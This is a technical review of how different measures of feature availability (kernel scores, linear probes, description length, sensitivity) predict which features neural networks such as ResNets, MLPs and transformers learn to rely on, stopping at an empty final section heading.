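Lim and colleagues' concern that a larger mean reduces a feature's final influence comes from their formula for the weights of a linear network. In their theory, the training examples form groups, such as waterbirds on water. If the groups' means are perpendicular and the loss is squared error, the final weight on the direction of a group's mean has magnitude

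w = π‖μ‖ / (s + π‖μ‖²)

where π is the group's share of the examples, ‖μ‖ is the length of its mean and s is the average variance within the groups. The corresponding eigenvalue is s + π‖μ‖². A larger mean raises the eigenvalue, but once the mean is large enough it lowers the weight.

However, a weight is not a contribution to the output. A network needs less weight on a larger signal to produce the same output. Multiplying the weight by the length of the mean gives the contribution for a typical member of the group:

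w‖μ‖ = π‖μ‖² / (s + π‖μ‖²)

The table uses a group that contains half the examples, with s = 1.

| Length of the mean | Eigenvalue | Weight | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 33 | 0.12 | 0.97 |

The contribution rises with the mean and then levels off near 1. It equals 1 − s/λ, where λ is the eigenvalue. In this model a larger eigenvalue therefore always means a larger contribution, which removes the concern about ranking. A smaller concern is that the score exaggerates differences in final influence among strong features. Between the last two rows, the eigenvalue almost quadruples but the contribution grows by only 9%.

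### Amplification against predictivity

Hermann and colleagues used a ReLU kernel to derive a condition for when a network favours a feature. They measured how sensitive the kernel's predictions are to rescaling each feature. For features with amplifications α and class means μ, the kernel is more sensitive to the shortcut than to the core feature when

α_s · μ_s > α_c · μ_c

For a core feature with predictivity 0.9 (μ = 1.28) and a shortcut with predictivity 0.85 (μ = 1.04), this happens when the shortcut is more than 1.24 times as strong. If the features are equally predictive, the kernel is more sensitive to the stronger one. For a linear kernel, the sensitivities are equal at every amplification.

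The condition gives the direction of the preference but not its size. The difference in sensitivity first appears in the ninth derivative, so it may be very small. The derivation also replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation and assumes that the spread within each class is small. If that spread shrinks while the means stay fixed, both features approach a predictivity of 1, and αμ is half the distance between the class means in the input. The inequality then compares two signal sizes, so it provides little evidence about how much amplification a worse feature needs to displace a better one. Lim and colleagues call the small-spread assumption risky because, in their formula, every contribution approaches 1 as s approaches zero, so the differences between features vanish.

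### Initial alignment

Other researchers compute scores from untrained networks without using the full kernel. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2022), in *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed*, compare a feature directly with the outputs of a network's units. Their initial alignment is

INAL(g) = max over units u of E_weights[ ( E_x[ g(x) · u(x) ] )² ]

The inner average measures how well one unit's output matches the feature over the inputs, and the outer average is over random starting weights. For a network with one hidden layer, this quantity ranks features the same way as the kernel score when only the output weights are trained, because both depend on the squared match between the feature and the hidden units.

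Abbe and colleagues prove that learning a function of evenly distributed bits requires some initial alignment. If the alignment shrinks faster than any inverse power of the number of input bits, a fully connected network of reasonable size cannot learn the function by noisy gradient descent in a reasonable number of steps. The proof requires adding irrelevant bits to the input. For a parity of k bits out of n, the alignment is roughly n^(−k), so, unlike program length, it falls steeply as k grows.

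They also estimated the alignment for three functions of 100 bits and trained a two-layer ReLU network on each. The majority function's alignment was about 20 times that of either the three-bit parity or the nine-step staircase function, and the network generalised well only on the majority function. On three pairs of CIFAR classes, a large difference in alignment went with a large difference in a convolutional network's accuracy. Each experiment had only three tasks, so the evidence for a ranking is weak. The network also learned each task separately, so the results concern whether it can learn a feature, not which of two features it would use.

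### Directions that the architecture favours

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, rank directions in the input without using any data. They draw many sets of starting weights, compute the gradient of the output with respect to the input, and average the product of that gradient with itself:

G = E_weights[ ∇ₓf(x) · ∇ₓf(x)ᵀ ]

The neural anisotropy directions are the eigenvectors of G, in order of decreasing eigenvalue. An untrained network's output is most sensitive to changes along the first direction. The method ranks linear features of equal strength, so it measures a part of availability that variance and complexity do not measure.

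To test the order, they built datasets in which a single direction separated the classes and noise filled the rest of the image. Networks such as ResNet-18 generalised well when the separating direction came early in the order, and worse the later it came. Logistic regression did better than large networks on some of these tasks. When the separating directions were patterns of different spatial frequency, the networks' accuracy varied much less across frequencies without the pooling layers, which combine neighbouring values.

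Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also made features compete. They took an order of directions from untrained networks and replaced the content of every CIFAR-10 training image along two neighbouring directions with a small signal that identified the class. They then tested a ResNet-18 on unaltered images. When the signal lay along the first directions in the order, test accuracy was very low, so the network had made little use of the other useful content in the photographs. When it lay along the last directions, the network classified the photographs almost as well as if there had been no signal. Because the signal was equally large and perfectly predictive in every version, and the order was found before training, this experiment is a better forecast of reliance than Lim and colleagues' test on Waterbirds. However, unaltered images still have natural content along the chosen directions, and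 some of the loss in accuracy may have occurred because the network mistook that content for the signal.

*Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2024) extends the result to a nonlinear feature. The two classes form concentric circles in a plane within a high-dimensional input, and all other directions contain noise. A fully connected network can learn the circular boundary in any plane, but a ResNet-18 seldom generalises when the plane is chosen at random. It succeeds when both axes of the plane lie along directions to which the untrained network is sensitive. If only one does, the network misses the signal along the other and fits noise instead. Rotating the plane changes neither the complexity of the circles nor their variance, so a score based only on those two quantities would be the same in both cases.

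## Where do the measures rank the same features differently?

Rotating a pair of circles can stop a ResNet-18 from learning them, although their complexity and variance stay the same. Such cases would matter little in practice if Paren is right that measures of simplicity are highly correlated outside carefully constructed functions. The measures he lists are the number of linear pieces, frequency, the number of parameters, decodability before training, dependence on a low-dimensional projection of the input, Kolmogorov complexity and V-information. He does not report a measured correlation between any two of them.

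His own experiments cannot test the claim, because every feature in them is a parity of half the bits in a string. Some measures disagree on these features. Longer strings need longer programs and more training, but a linear probe on the raw input is at chance for every string of three or more bits, and average sensitivity is one half for every even length. These disagreements don't contradict the claim, because it allows exceptions for constructed functions such as parities.

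### How strong would the correlation have to be?

A proper test needs many features that were not designed to make the measures disagree. The experimenter would compute every measure for each feature, using inputs in which the features vary independently, and report the correlation between each pair of measures. Repeating each measurement with new random seeds would show how much of any disagreement is noise.

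Availability is mostly used to decide which of two features a network will prefer, so the useful question is how often two measures order a pair of features the same way. If the two scores jointly follow a bell curve with correlation r, this probability is

P(same order) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Two measures with a correlation of 0.5 rank 67% of feature pairs in the same order. At 0.9 they agree on 86%, so even highly correlated measures can disagree about one pair in seven. Agreement on 90% of pairs requires a correlation of about 0.95.

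No published study appears to have computed decodability, description length, program length, signal strength and the kernel score for one common set of features. The existing comparisons cover two or a few measures at a time:

| Measures | Features | Agreement | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layers needed and training time needed | 10,000 features of an ImageNet network | Correlation of nearly 0.5 | Fel and colleagues |
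| Prediction depth and the uncertainty of linear models | Five image sets | Same order for all 10 pairs | Murali and colleagues |
| Parameters needed and size of the region in weight space | Four cues in DSprites | Same order for 5 of 6 pairs | Scimeca and colleagues |
| Several complexity scores for truth tables | Functions computed by random networks | All correlated | Valle Pérez and colleagues |
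| Probe accuracy and description length | Real and random word tags | Opposite order in 8 of 10 probe settings | Voita and Titov |

Only the comparison in the top row uses a large number of natural features, and its correlation implies that the two scores rank about two in three pairs of features in the same order. Both scores come from linear probes on the same network, which should, if anything, make them agree more. Noise in the scores would lower the correlation, so the true agreement could be higher. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* also links its layer score to redundancy, which other researchers have used as a measure of complexity, but these are two measures of the same kind.

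The reversal that Voita and Titov found is the clearest disagreement in the table, but it involves random tags, which are extremely artificial labels. The evidence so far neither confirms nor refutes Paren's claim for natural features.

### Six features under seven measures

The table below compares six kinds of feature. In the four-point example with inputs (2a, b), the strong linear feature is a, the weak linear feature is b, and XOR is ab. The long parity uses 15 of 32 bits. The background and the small object appear together in photographs. D marks entries derived from a definition or a worked example, M marks entries that researchers measured, and a question mark means unknown.

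| Measure | Strong linear | Weak linear | XOR | Long parity | Large background | Small object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of a linear probe on the raw input | 100% (D) | 100% (D) | chance (D) | chance (D) | ? | ? |
| Accuracy of a linear probe on an untrained network | 100% with ten units (D) | 100% with ten units (D) | 100% with ten units (D), chance in a 32-bit input (M) | chance at practical widths (D) | ? | ? |
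| Description length of 1,000 labels, briefly trained linear probe | 411 bits (D) | 744 bits (D) | 1,000 bits (D) | about 1,000 bits (D) | ? | ? |
| Program length | short (D) | short (D) | short (D) | short (D) | ? | ? |
| Complexity score from a network's layers | low (D) | low (D) | higher (D) | ? | low for sky, sea and grass (M) | high for ears and whiskers (M) |
| Signal strength | variance 4 (D) | variance 1 (D) | no direct signal (D) | no direct signal (D) | larger area (D) | smaller area (D) |
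| Kernel score, both layers train | 0.70 (D) | 0.18 (D) | 0.22 (D) | near 0 (D) | lower (M) | higher (M) |

Scores are comparable only between features of the same input, so the score for XOR can't be compared with the score for a background. Even for features of the same input, the measures give several different orders. Program length hardly separates XOR from a linear feature, and a linear probe on ten random units does not separate them at all. A linear probe on the raw input ranks both linear features above XOR but cannot rank one linear feature above the other. The kernel score ranks the strong linear feature first and XOR slightly ahead of the weak linear feature, but XOR and the weak feature swap places when the hidden units have offsets.

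Another plausible measure, the number of hidden layers a network needs to compute a feature, would not separate XOR from the long parity, because both need one. The parity depends only on how many of the 15 bits are 1, and a single hidden layer of 15 ReLU units can turn that count into a zigzag that alternates between 0 and 1. However, gradient training has almost no chance of finding the weights for the parity.

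The last two columns are the most important in practice and the least complete. The layer scores come from ImageNet features that resemble a background or a part of an animal, so they do not describe one pair of competing cues. The kernel scores come from Lim and colleagues' Waterbirds images with smaller birds. On those images, the kernel score misranked the background, and area was the better guide. But the unbalanced training images affected the kernel scores, and a score computed on balanced images might have agreed with area.

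Most of the disagreements in the table involve constructed functions, which Paren excludes. Signal strength is a more serious problem for his argument, because natural features often differ in size and brightness. Making a cue larger or brighter changes the input but not the complexity of the function that computes the cue's value. The measures on his list could therefore be closely correlated and still fail to capture much of what makes a feature available.

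### When does a measure register a change of scale?

Multiplying a cue's signal by α doesn't change the program that checks the cue's sign. It also doesn't change the accuracy or loss of the best linear probe on the input, because dividing the probe's weight by α compensates for the scaling. But Hermann and colleagues found that the scaling does change how much ReLU networks rely on the cue. Whether a probe can detect the scaling depends on how the experimenter fits the probe.

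A penalty on large weights makes the probe's loss depend on scale, because a faint cue needs a large weight. If a linear regression minimises the average squared error plus λ times the squared weight, its output for a cue with values of +α and −α is

α² / (α² + λ)

times the correct label. With λ = 1, the output in the four-point example has magnitude 0.8 for a, where α = 2, and 0.5 for b, where α = 1. The squared errors are 0.04 and 0.25. Both outputs have the right sign at every point, though, so the accuracy is 100% for both features. An experimenter who reports only accuracy would miss the difference even with a penalty.

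Stopping training early has a similar effect, because the weight for a faint cue grows more slowly. This is why the briefly trained probe in the table gives a and b different description lengths.

Accuracy can depend on scale even without a penalty when the probe has more inputs than training examples. Many sets of weights then fit the examples perfectly, and gradient training on squared error from zero weights finds the smallest such set. Suppose that one input carries the cue at strength α and p other inputs carry independent noise with a variance of 1. With n training examples, where n is much smaller than p, the accuracy on new examples is approximately

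Φ( α² · √(n/p) )

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell-curve draw falls below t. For 100 examples and 10,000 noisy inputs:

| Strength of the cue | Accuracy of the probe |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 54% |
| 2 | 66% |
| 4 | 95% |

With 20,000 examples, ordinary least squares would find the cue exactly, and the accuracy would be 100% in every row.

Hermann and Lampinen's Trifeature probes on AlexNet's last convolutional layer could be sensitive to scale, because the layer has 9,216 activations after pooling and the training sets with uncorrelated features had only 3,430 images. They tried six penalties, including none, and six learning rates, and kept the probe with the highest validation accuracy. This search reduces the dependence on scale because it can select a weaker penalty or faster training for a faint feature. For the binary strings, they used no penalty and one learning rate,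 but every input bit had the same scale. None of these experiments varied a feature's strength, so they don't show how much the scores would have changed with it.

A random nonlinear layer can also register scale, because amplifying one cue changes which hidden units are active together. In the four-point example, this effect all but disappears with ten random ReLU units, but a penalty restores it at any width. For a very wide random ReLU layer, the kernel matrix has eigenvalues of 8 for a, 2 for b and 1.22 for ab. A probe with penalty λ multiplies the correct label by

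eigenvalue / (eigenvalue + λ)

With a penalty of λ = 2, the outputs are 0.80, 0.50 and 0.38, which is the same ranking that the kernel score gives for a network that trains only its output weights. Without a penalty, all three are 1. Much of the disagreement between decodability and the kernel score in this example therefore comes from removing the penalty and counting only correct answers.

The same choice affects the complexity score computed from a network's layers. Fel and colleagues describe their predictors as linear probes with a Gaussian prior, which is equivalent to a squared penalty on the weights. A score computed that way would depend on the scale of the activations, unlike the share of variance explained by an ordinary regression.

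A measure that ignores scale is sometimes a better predictor than one that registers it. After long training on data with enough conflicts between the features, a linear network's decisions don't depend on the features' strength, although its kernel score does. A measure that ignores scale would therefore be right about this network, but it would be wrong about a ReLU network trained on the same data.

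### Texture and shape

Shape was more decodable than texture in untrained networks on Trifeature, but networks trained on ImageNet classified cue-conflict images mainly by texture. The two results differ in the images, the training data and the quantity measured, so the contrast may not show that decodability predicts the wrong feature.

"Texture" also means different things in the two experiments. Hermann and Lampinen made each Trifeature texture recognisable within a square of at most 10 × 10 pixels, varied its colour independently, and drew the shapes within a square 128 pixels wide. In cue-conflict images, the texture also covers the background, and Burgert and colleagues point out that it includes colour and fragments of outlines. A network that classifies such an image by its "texture" may be using several cues at once.

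These differences do not explain the whole reversal. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images with conflicting shape and texture cues. Some networks learned to name the shape and others the texture, using 5% to 100% of the training images. The networks learned shape at least as easily as texture. The fairest comparison uses Navon's large letters made of small letters, because both tasks have the same best possible error rate. AlexNet learned shape from these images with fewer examples and in less time. For the cue-conflict images, nobody knows how much information about each cue the images retain.

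Shape is therefore at least as available as texture by both learning speed and untrained decodability. Neither measure tests for a bias toward one cue, because each network had to learn one cue while the other varied independently. But the two results together make it less likely that convolutional networks are biased toward texture regardless of their training data.

Networks may rely on texture because it predicts ImageNet's labels better than shape does. The dataset contains many dog breeds, and Hermann, Chen and Kornblith suggest that a network needs texture to tell similarly shaped breeds apart. To reduce the influence of the labels, they trained networks on other tasks, such as recognising how far an image had been rotated. All of these networks still classified by texture most of the time. This is only weak evidence that the labels are not the sole cause, because they then trained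 new classification layers on top of the frozen convolutional ones, and those layers could again rely on whatever predicted the labels.

Burgert and colleagues provide further evidence that the data affect which cues a model relies on. When they suppressed one cue at a time, models trained on ordinary photographs depended most on shape, models for medical images depended most on colour, and models for remote sensing relied more strongly on texture. The cues may also differ in size and contrast between these fields, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of predictivity.

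Cropping can make shape worse evidence than it is in the original photographs. Standard ImageNet training cuts a random region from each image, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. In a photograph of an animal, that region may contain plenty of fur but little of the outline. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith compared random cropping with cropping around the centre. They measured shape bias, which is the share of decisions that matched shape among all those that matched either shape or texture.

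| Network | Random crops | Centre crops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% |
| VGG16 | 11.2% | 15.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% |

Centre crops raised the shape bias of every network, but none reached 50%, so cropping is only part of the explanation. Hermann and Lampinen did not crop the Trifeature images.

Combining larger crops with other changes to the training images reversed the preference. Each row of the next table includes the changes from the rows above it.

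| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion added | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur added | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise added | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops cover at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Changes applied more often | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Training three times as long | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The same architecture can therefore rely more on shape or more on texture, depending on its training images. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 5.5 percentage points as shape bias rose, as one would expect if texture is useful evidence there. It may also have fallen because the altered training images looked less like the test images.

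Finally, a network can classify images by texture even when shape is highly decodable from its layers. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith extracted more information about shape from the later layers of ImageNet networks than the networks' decisions reflected. The Trifeature and ImageNet results would therefore be compatible even if they had come from the same images.

The training data are the best-supported explanation, because changing them reversed the preference while the architecture stayed the same. An experimenter could check whether the measures still conflict by making shape and texture equally predictive, as Hermann and Lampinen did, and then testing the trained networks on uncropped images in which the two cues disagree.

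### Why the measures disagree

The measures can rank the same features differently depending on what the experimenter holds fixed, which learner a measure assumes, and when the measurement takes place. An experimenter can separate these causes by changing one at a time.

Area and description length disagree when one varies while the other stays fixed. Marty and colleagues put a small watermark in the rightmost column of pixels in images of handwritten digits. They chose each watermark from a bank of random patterns that helped to predict the label, and varied the number of patterns. A larger bank does not enlarge the watermark, so by area the watermark is equally available. But a network has more patterns to learn, so the description is longer, and networks needed more training images before they relied on the watermark more than on the digit. In the rescaling examples, strength changes while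 program length stays fixed. The texture case also belongs here, because ImageNet training does not keep the two cues equally predictive.

The measures can also disagree when the images and labels are identical, because they assume different learners. Program length assumes an ideal learner that can search all programs, so it treats a long parity as simple. A linear probe assumes that the next stage of processing can only add up weighted activations. According to *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021), many neuroscientists adopt this restriction because they consider it the most faithful model of how a later brain region reads an earlier one. The paper objects that many computations in the branches of neurons are nonlinear, as are the vast majority of transformations between layers in language models. A linear probe can therefore underestimate how usable a feature is. The paper suggests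 description length as an alternative, because it can measure how hard a feature is to extract instead of whether a linear rule can extract it. The experimenter must still choose a probe, its penalty and its training time, and these choices determine whether the score depends on scale.

Even for one learner, the ranking can depend on whether the features are measured before or after training. In Hermann and Lampinen's binary task, a small nonlinear decoder could in principle compute the XOR feature from the raw input, because the feature is the parity of two bits. But after the network was trained on data with a highly predictive linear feature, a decoder with 64 hidden units and 2,048 training examples could not reliably recover XOR from the last hidden layer, and did only slightly better than a linear decoder. XOR was much easier to decode from the same layer when the linear feature was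 a poor predictor, although XOR's own predictivity was 0.9 throughout. The linear feature remained fairly decodable even when it was useless for the task. XOR's score after training therefore depended on how predictive the linear feature had been, which could not affect a score from the untrained network.

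## Does a feature's availability change with architecture, pretraining and training budget?

A feature's program length, pixel area and variance depend only on the data, so these scores are the same for every network. If two networks trained on the same data prefer different features, no such score can predict both preferences. For example, on Lim and colleagues' photographs of cats and dogs, pretraining made a ResNet-18 rely less on colour and more on the animal.

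A score based only on the data can still work if networks differ only in how hard each feature is for them to learn. The fully connected network, the ResNet and the transformer that Scimeca and colleagues trained on DSprites all relied most on colour, so a single ranking could have predicted the dominant feature for all three. The score is inadequate when changing the network reverses the order of two features, or changes how much more predictive the harder feature must be for the network to rely on it over the easier one.

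### Parities in two architectures

Paren trained a fully connected network, also called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and a small GPT-type transformer on the same parities. The transformer treats the bits as a sequence of tokens and uses attention to combine information from different positions.

Each feature was a string of d bits, half of which counted towards the parity. To learn the parity, a network has to find the right half. There are 252 possible choices for 10 bits, 12,870 for 16 and 705,432 for 22, so Paren treats a longer string as a less available feature. Each run lasted up to 10,000 steps of 256 examples, and he averaged at least five runs per setting. In a second series, he gave the transformer 1.25 steps per training example, or 100,000 steps for 80,000 examples. The table shows the longest parity that each network learned reliably.

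| Training examples | MLP, 10,000 steps | Transformer, 10,000 steps | Transformer, 1.25 steps per example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 | 16 bits | 16 bits | 16 bits |
| 80,000 | 22 bits | 10 bits | 18 bits |

With 8,000 examples, the two architectures had the same limit. With ten times as many and the same number of steps, the MLP's limit rose and the transformer's fell. The transformer's accuracy was 97.5% at 12 bits, 90% at 14 and 50% at 18, which is chance. (An average of 90% is what four perfect runs and one at chance would give.)

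Both architectures still learned short parities more easily than long ones, so changing the architecture did not reverse the order of any two features in this experiment. But the same difference in length can increase the difficulty of learning far more for one network than for another.

The trade-off between length and predictivity also differed between the MLP and the transformer, so no single conversion from bits to predictivity can fit both. Averaged over the dataset sizes, the transformer's accuracy fell less than the MLP's as predictivity dropped, but more as the strings got longer. When Paren made the parities disagree with some of the labels, the MLP often memorised the wrong labels, while the transformer more often found the underlying rule.

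With enough data and training, this difference mattered little for short strings. Paren paired an 8-bit feature with a predictivity of 0.85 with a second feature of 6 to 12 bits and a predictivity of 0.5 to 1. Given at least 80,000 examples, both architectures learned to use the more predictive feature in every case. The MLP needed only 10,000 steps, while the transformer was trained for at least 100,000.

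### Why did more data slow the transformer down?

In every full run of 10,000 steps, the network processes 2.56 million examples, which is about 320 passes over a training set of 8,000 or about 32 over one of 80,000. On an 18-bit parity with 2,400 training examples, the transformer memorised the examples, fitting 99.3% of them but scoring only 53.7% on new strings. With 80,000 examples, it learned almost nothing and fitted only 50.6% of the training set. When Paren increased the steps to 100,000, the transformer learned the parity perfectly.

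Paren concludes that more diverse data slows the transformer's training, but his results for 12 bits suggest a different cause. There are 4,096 strings of 12 bits, and a random sample of 8,000 contains about 86% of them. When Paren drew fresh examples at every step, the transformer saw each string about 625 times. The number of distinct strings was therefore nearly the same in both cases, but accuracy was 100% with the fixed sample and 50% with fresh examples.

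A fixed sample and fresh examples differ more in how evenly the strings occur. In a fixed sample of 8,000, some strings appear several times and others never, and this imbalance lasts throughout training, whereas with fresh examples it averages out. Gradient training can learn parities when the input bits are unevenly distributed, so accidental imbalances in a small sample might help in a similar way. Paren cites work on repeated data that attributes faster training partly to such sampling biases. If this is the cause, a feature's availability to a transformer can depend on accidental imbalances in the sample, even when the feature's program and predictivity stay the same.

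Paren also reports that larger datasets were still slower to fit when the number of training steps grew with them. On a 22-bit parity, the transformer fitted 90.4% of 24,000 training examples but only 77.1% of 240,000, even with ten times as many steps. However, its accuracy on new strings was 59.7% with the smaller set and 70.2% with the larger one. Much of the better fit to the smaller set was therefore memorisation, which is easier with fewer examples, so this comparison is weak evidence that the transformer learns the parity itself more slowly from more data.

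A schedule can combine the advantages of small and large datasets. Paren first trained the transformer on 8,000 of 80,000 training examples and then gave it the rest. Of the three schedules he tried, the best used the small subset for 90% of the steps.

Training time alone can also determine whether a network memorises or learns a rule. In *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. It fitted the training examples early, but its accuracy on new ones stayed low from about epoch 500 to epoch 9,800 and then rose abruptly. An experimenter who stopped at epoch 5,000 would have concluded that the rule was unavailable to this network.

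### One strong feature and five weak ones

In another of Paren's experiments, each input contained five weak features, each with a predictivity of 0.6, and one strong feature that always gave the correct label. The weak features had 2, 4 or 6 bits each, and the strong one had between 2 and 14. A network using only the weak features could reach at most 68% accuracy, by taking their majority vote. Paren trained the networks for 100,000 steps, ten times as long as in the basic experiment.

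With 8,000 examples, both architectures fitted about 99.9% of the training set but had trouble learning to use a strong feature of 10 bits or more. When the weak features had only 2 bits each, both architectures failed only when the strong feature had 14 bits. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the weak features' availability, because longer weak features also add bits that are irrelevant to the strong one. A 10-bit strong feature depends on 5 bits. There are 15,504 ways to choose 5 bits from the 20 that vary in an input with 2-bit weak features, and 658,008 ways to choose them from the 40 that vary with 6-bit weak features. The strong feature was therefore harder to find in the longer input, which may explain why the results seem to contradict the idea that easier shortcuts do more to keep a network from learning the core feature.

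When Paren drew fresh examples at every step to prevent the networks from memorising a training set, the MLP's accuracy improved in all settings, while the transformer's often fell. The effect of this change on the use of the strong feature thus depended on the architecture. Paren measured accuracy, not which features the networks relied on when the features disagreed, so a low score could mean that the transformer relied on the weak features or that it learned very little.

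His last dataset had five features of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 bits, with predictivities rising from 60% to 100%. With 8,000 examples, a small transformer reached about 78% accuracy, which is far above the best MLP and close to what the 8-bit feature alone would give. With more data, the MLPs overtook the transformers.

### How fair is the comparison?

At the same width setting, Paren's transformer has about 35 times as many parameters as his MLP. He chose the sizes so that both would succeed on some parities and fail on others, because there is no clearly fair way to match the two models. An MLP with about 2,000 parameters reliably learned parities of up to 18 bits from fresh examples, whereas a transformer with about 40,000 struggled with 8 bits, so a lack of parameters does not explain the transformer's difficulties.

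The training settings also differed. Only the transformer had weight decay, gradient clipping (a cap on the size of each update) and dropout, which randomly sets some activations to zero during training. Dropout could be especially harmful for a parity, because the answer depends on every relevant bit. The transformer's learning rate was a third of the MLP's, but the trends were the same when Paren repeated some experiments at the higher rate. Attention may therefore not explain the whole difference between the two models' results.

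Small differences between the averages are also unreliable. Both series of transformer runs include a setting with 8,000 examples and 10,000 steps. At 18 bits, its average accuracy was 75.7% in one series and 70.5% in the other.

### Transformers and low sensitivity

Paren attributes his results to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers. Other researchers describe this bias as a preference for functions with low sensitivity, whose output rarely changes when the input changes slightly. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) found that transformers with random weights tend to compute less sensitive functions than LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes a sequence one item at a time. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) explains the bias theoretically by showing that, for long inputs, a transformer can fit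 a sensitive function only with finely tuned weights, and small changes to those weights raise the loss sharply.

Vasudeva and colleagues extended the measure to images and text. They added random noise to one image patch or word at a time and recorded how often the trained network's prediction changed.

| Dataset | Transformers | Other networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.001 and 0.005 | 0.08 (ResNet-18), 0.08 (ConvMixer), 0.37 (DenseNet-121) |
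| Images of clothing | 0.010 | 0.045 (convolutional network), 0.051 and 0.056 (MLPs) |
| Sentence pairs (MRPC) | 0.002 | 0.15 (LSTM) |
| Question pairs (QQP) | 0.03 | 0.09 (LSTM) |

The networks compared on CIFAR-10 had similar training accuracy. ConvMixer also divides images into patches but has no attention, so patches alone do not explain the transformers' low sensitivity.

Paren's transformer learned 10-bit parities more easily than 18-bit ones. Sensitivity can explain this only if it is measured as a total, the average number of bits whose flip would change the answer. Total sensitivity rises from 5 for 10 bits to 9 for 18 bits, while average sensitivity is one half at both lengths.

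A stricter version of the theory conflicts with other measures even on a very simple feature. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, for long enough inputs, transformers with random weights compute functions that have at least one input where flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. FIRST, the function that copies the first bit, is linear and has a very short program, but the theory predicts that transformers are effectively unable to learn it, because flipping the first bit always changes the output.

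Vasudeva and colleagues also trained a one-layer attention model on data where either of two features was enough to predict the label. One feature was a rare token that identified the class, and the other was which class's typical tokens were in the majority. In the first dataset, the rare token appeared three times per sequence and the majority was 3 to 2. The model relied on the rare token, and its accuracy fell to zero when the researchers replaced that token with the other class's. In the second dataset, the rare token appeared once and the majority was 12 to 5, and the model relied on the majority. In both datasets, the model relied on the feature that gave the less sensitive predictor.

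Signal strength would have predicted the same choices, so the experiment cannot distinguish a preference for low sensitivity from a preference for strong signals. The rare token's margin was three against one in the first dataset and one against seven in the second.

Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, tested the preference more directly. They randomly flipped some input bits during training but kept the labels of the original strings, then tested the networks on unaltered strings. When the task was to compute the majority of 5 bits in strings of 20 or 40 bits, the median transformer did better than the best of 300 LSTMs. Transformers also learned a 4-bit parity from noisy strings more often than LSTMs did.

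Transformers, however, failed on most functions that depended on a few randomly chosen bits. Part of this failure is statistically justified. Suppose the label is 1 only when three particular bits are all 1, and each bit has a 30% chance of being flipped before the network sees it. If the network sees 111, the chance that all three bits were originally 1 is 0.7³, or 34%. The best prediction is therefore always 0, so training on such strings does not favor learning the original function.

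To remove this justification, Peters and colleagues constructed a target function for which a much less sensitive alternative was almost as accurate on the noisy strings. The transformers converged on the alternative, while the LSTMs memorised the training data and learned neither function. When the researchers added a sensitivity reward to the loss, the transformers learned the target function, but only for a narrow range of reward sizes. Changing the training objective was therefore enough to change which of two nearly equally predictive functions the same architecture learned. This is much better evidence than the failures on random functions, but it comes from one specially constructed target.

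### Networks that prefer complex functions

Not all neural networks have a simplicity bias. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) measured the complexity of functions computed by networks with random weights, using frequency, polynomial order and Lempel-Ziv compression. ReLU networks almost always computed simple functions, whatever their depth or weight size. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activations, the functions became much more complex as the networks got deeper or their weights got larger. Residual connections, as in a ResNet, kept the functions simple. Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a fixed mean and variance, removed the effect of larger weights. Network width made no difference.

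These choices also affected which feature a trained network used. Teney and colleagues placed handwritten digits beside a band of colour and trained two-layer networks to output a number that matched both the digit's value and the colour's intensity. They multiplied the input to each activation function by a constant. With tanh, sine and Gaussian activations, the networks relied on colour when the constant was small. Their accuracy on the digit rose with a medium constant and fell again with a large one. The images and labels were the same in every case, so a score computed from them alone could not have predicted the shift.

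The constant also multiplies the gradients of the weights inside the activation function, so some of the shift may come from a change in training speed, although Teney and colleagues say that the constant has no side effects on optimisation.

Complexity alone does not determine which tasks suit a network. Teney and colleagues trained networks on several versions of a task based on remainders after division, some varying more rapidly than others. ReLU networks generalised only on the slowest-varying version. Some networks with other activations learned all the versions if the constant was large enough, but others failed at every setting. The team also built a network with no preference between low and high frequencies, and found it practically useless.

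The form of the output matters too. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, the same MLPs either classified images or predicted the class number as a quantity. Activation functions optimised for each dataset were barely better than ReLUs for classification but clearly better for regression, where the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. Measuring how easily a ReLU network learned these classes would give different results for the two tasks, although the images and classes were identical.

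In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to transformers. They optimised the activation and attention functions for one task, froze them, and trained new networks from scratch. On four-digit addition and nested arithmetic, the new networks learned two to three times as fast as a standard transformer, even though the standard model used its highest stable learning rate. Most gains did not carry over to other algorithmic tasks, where many of the altered transformers did worse than the standard one. On ordinary text, the improvements were small but transferred better between datasets. Each network learned only one task at a time, so the study shows that learning speed depends on the architecture, but not which of several competing features a network would favour.

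### What pretraining changes

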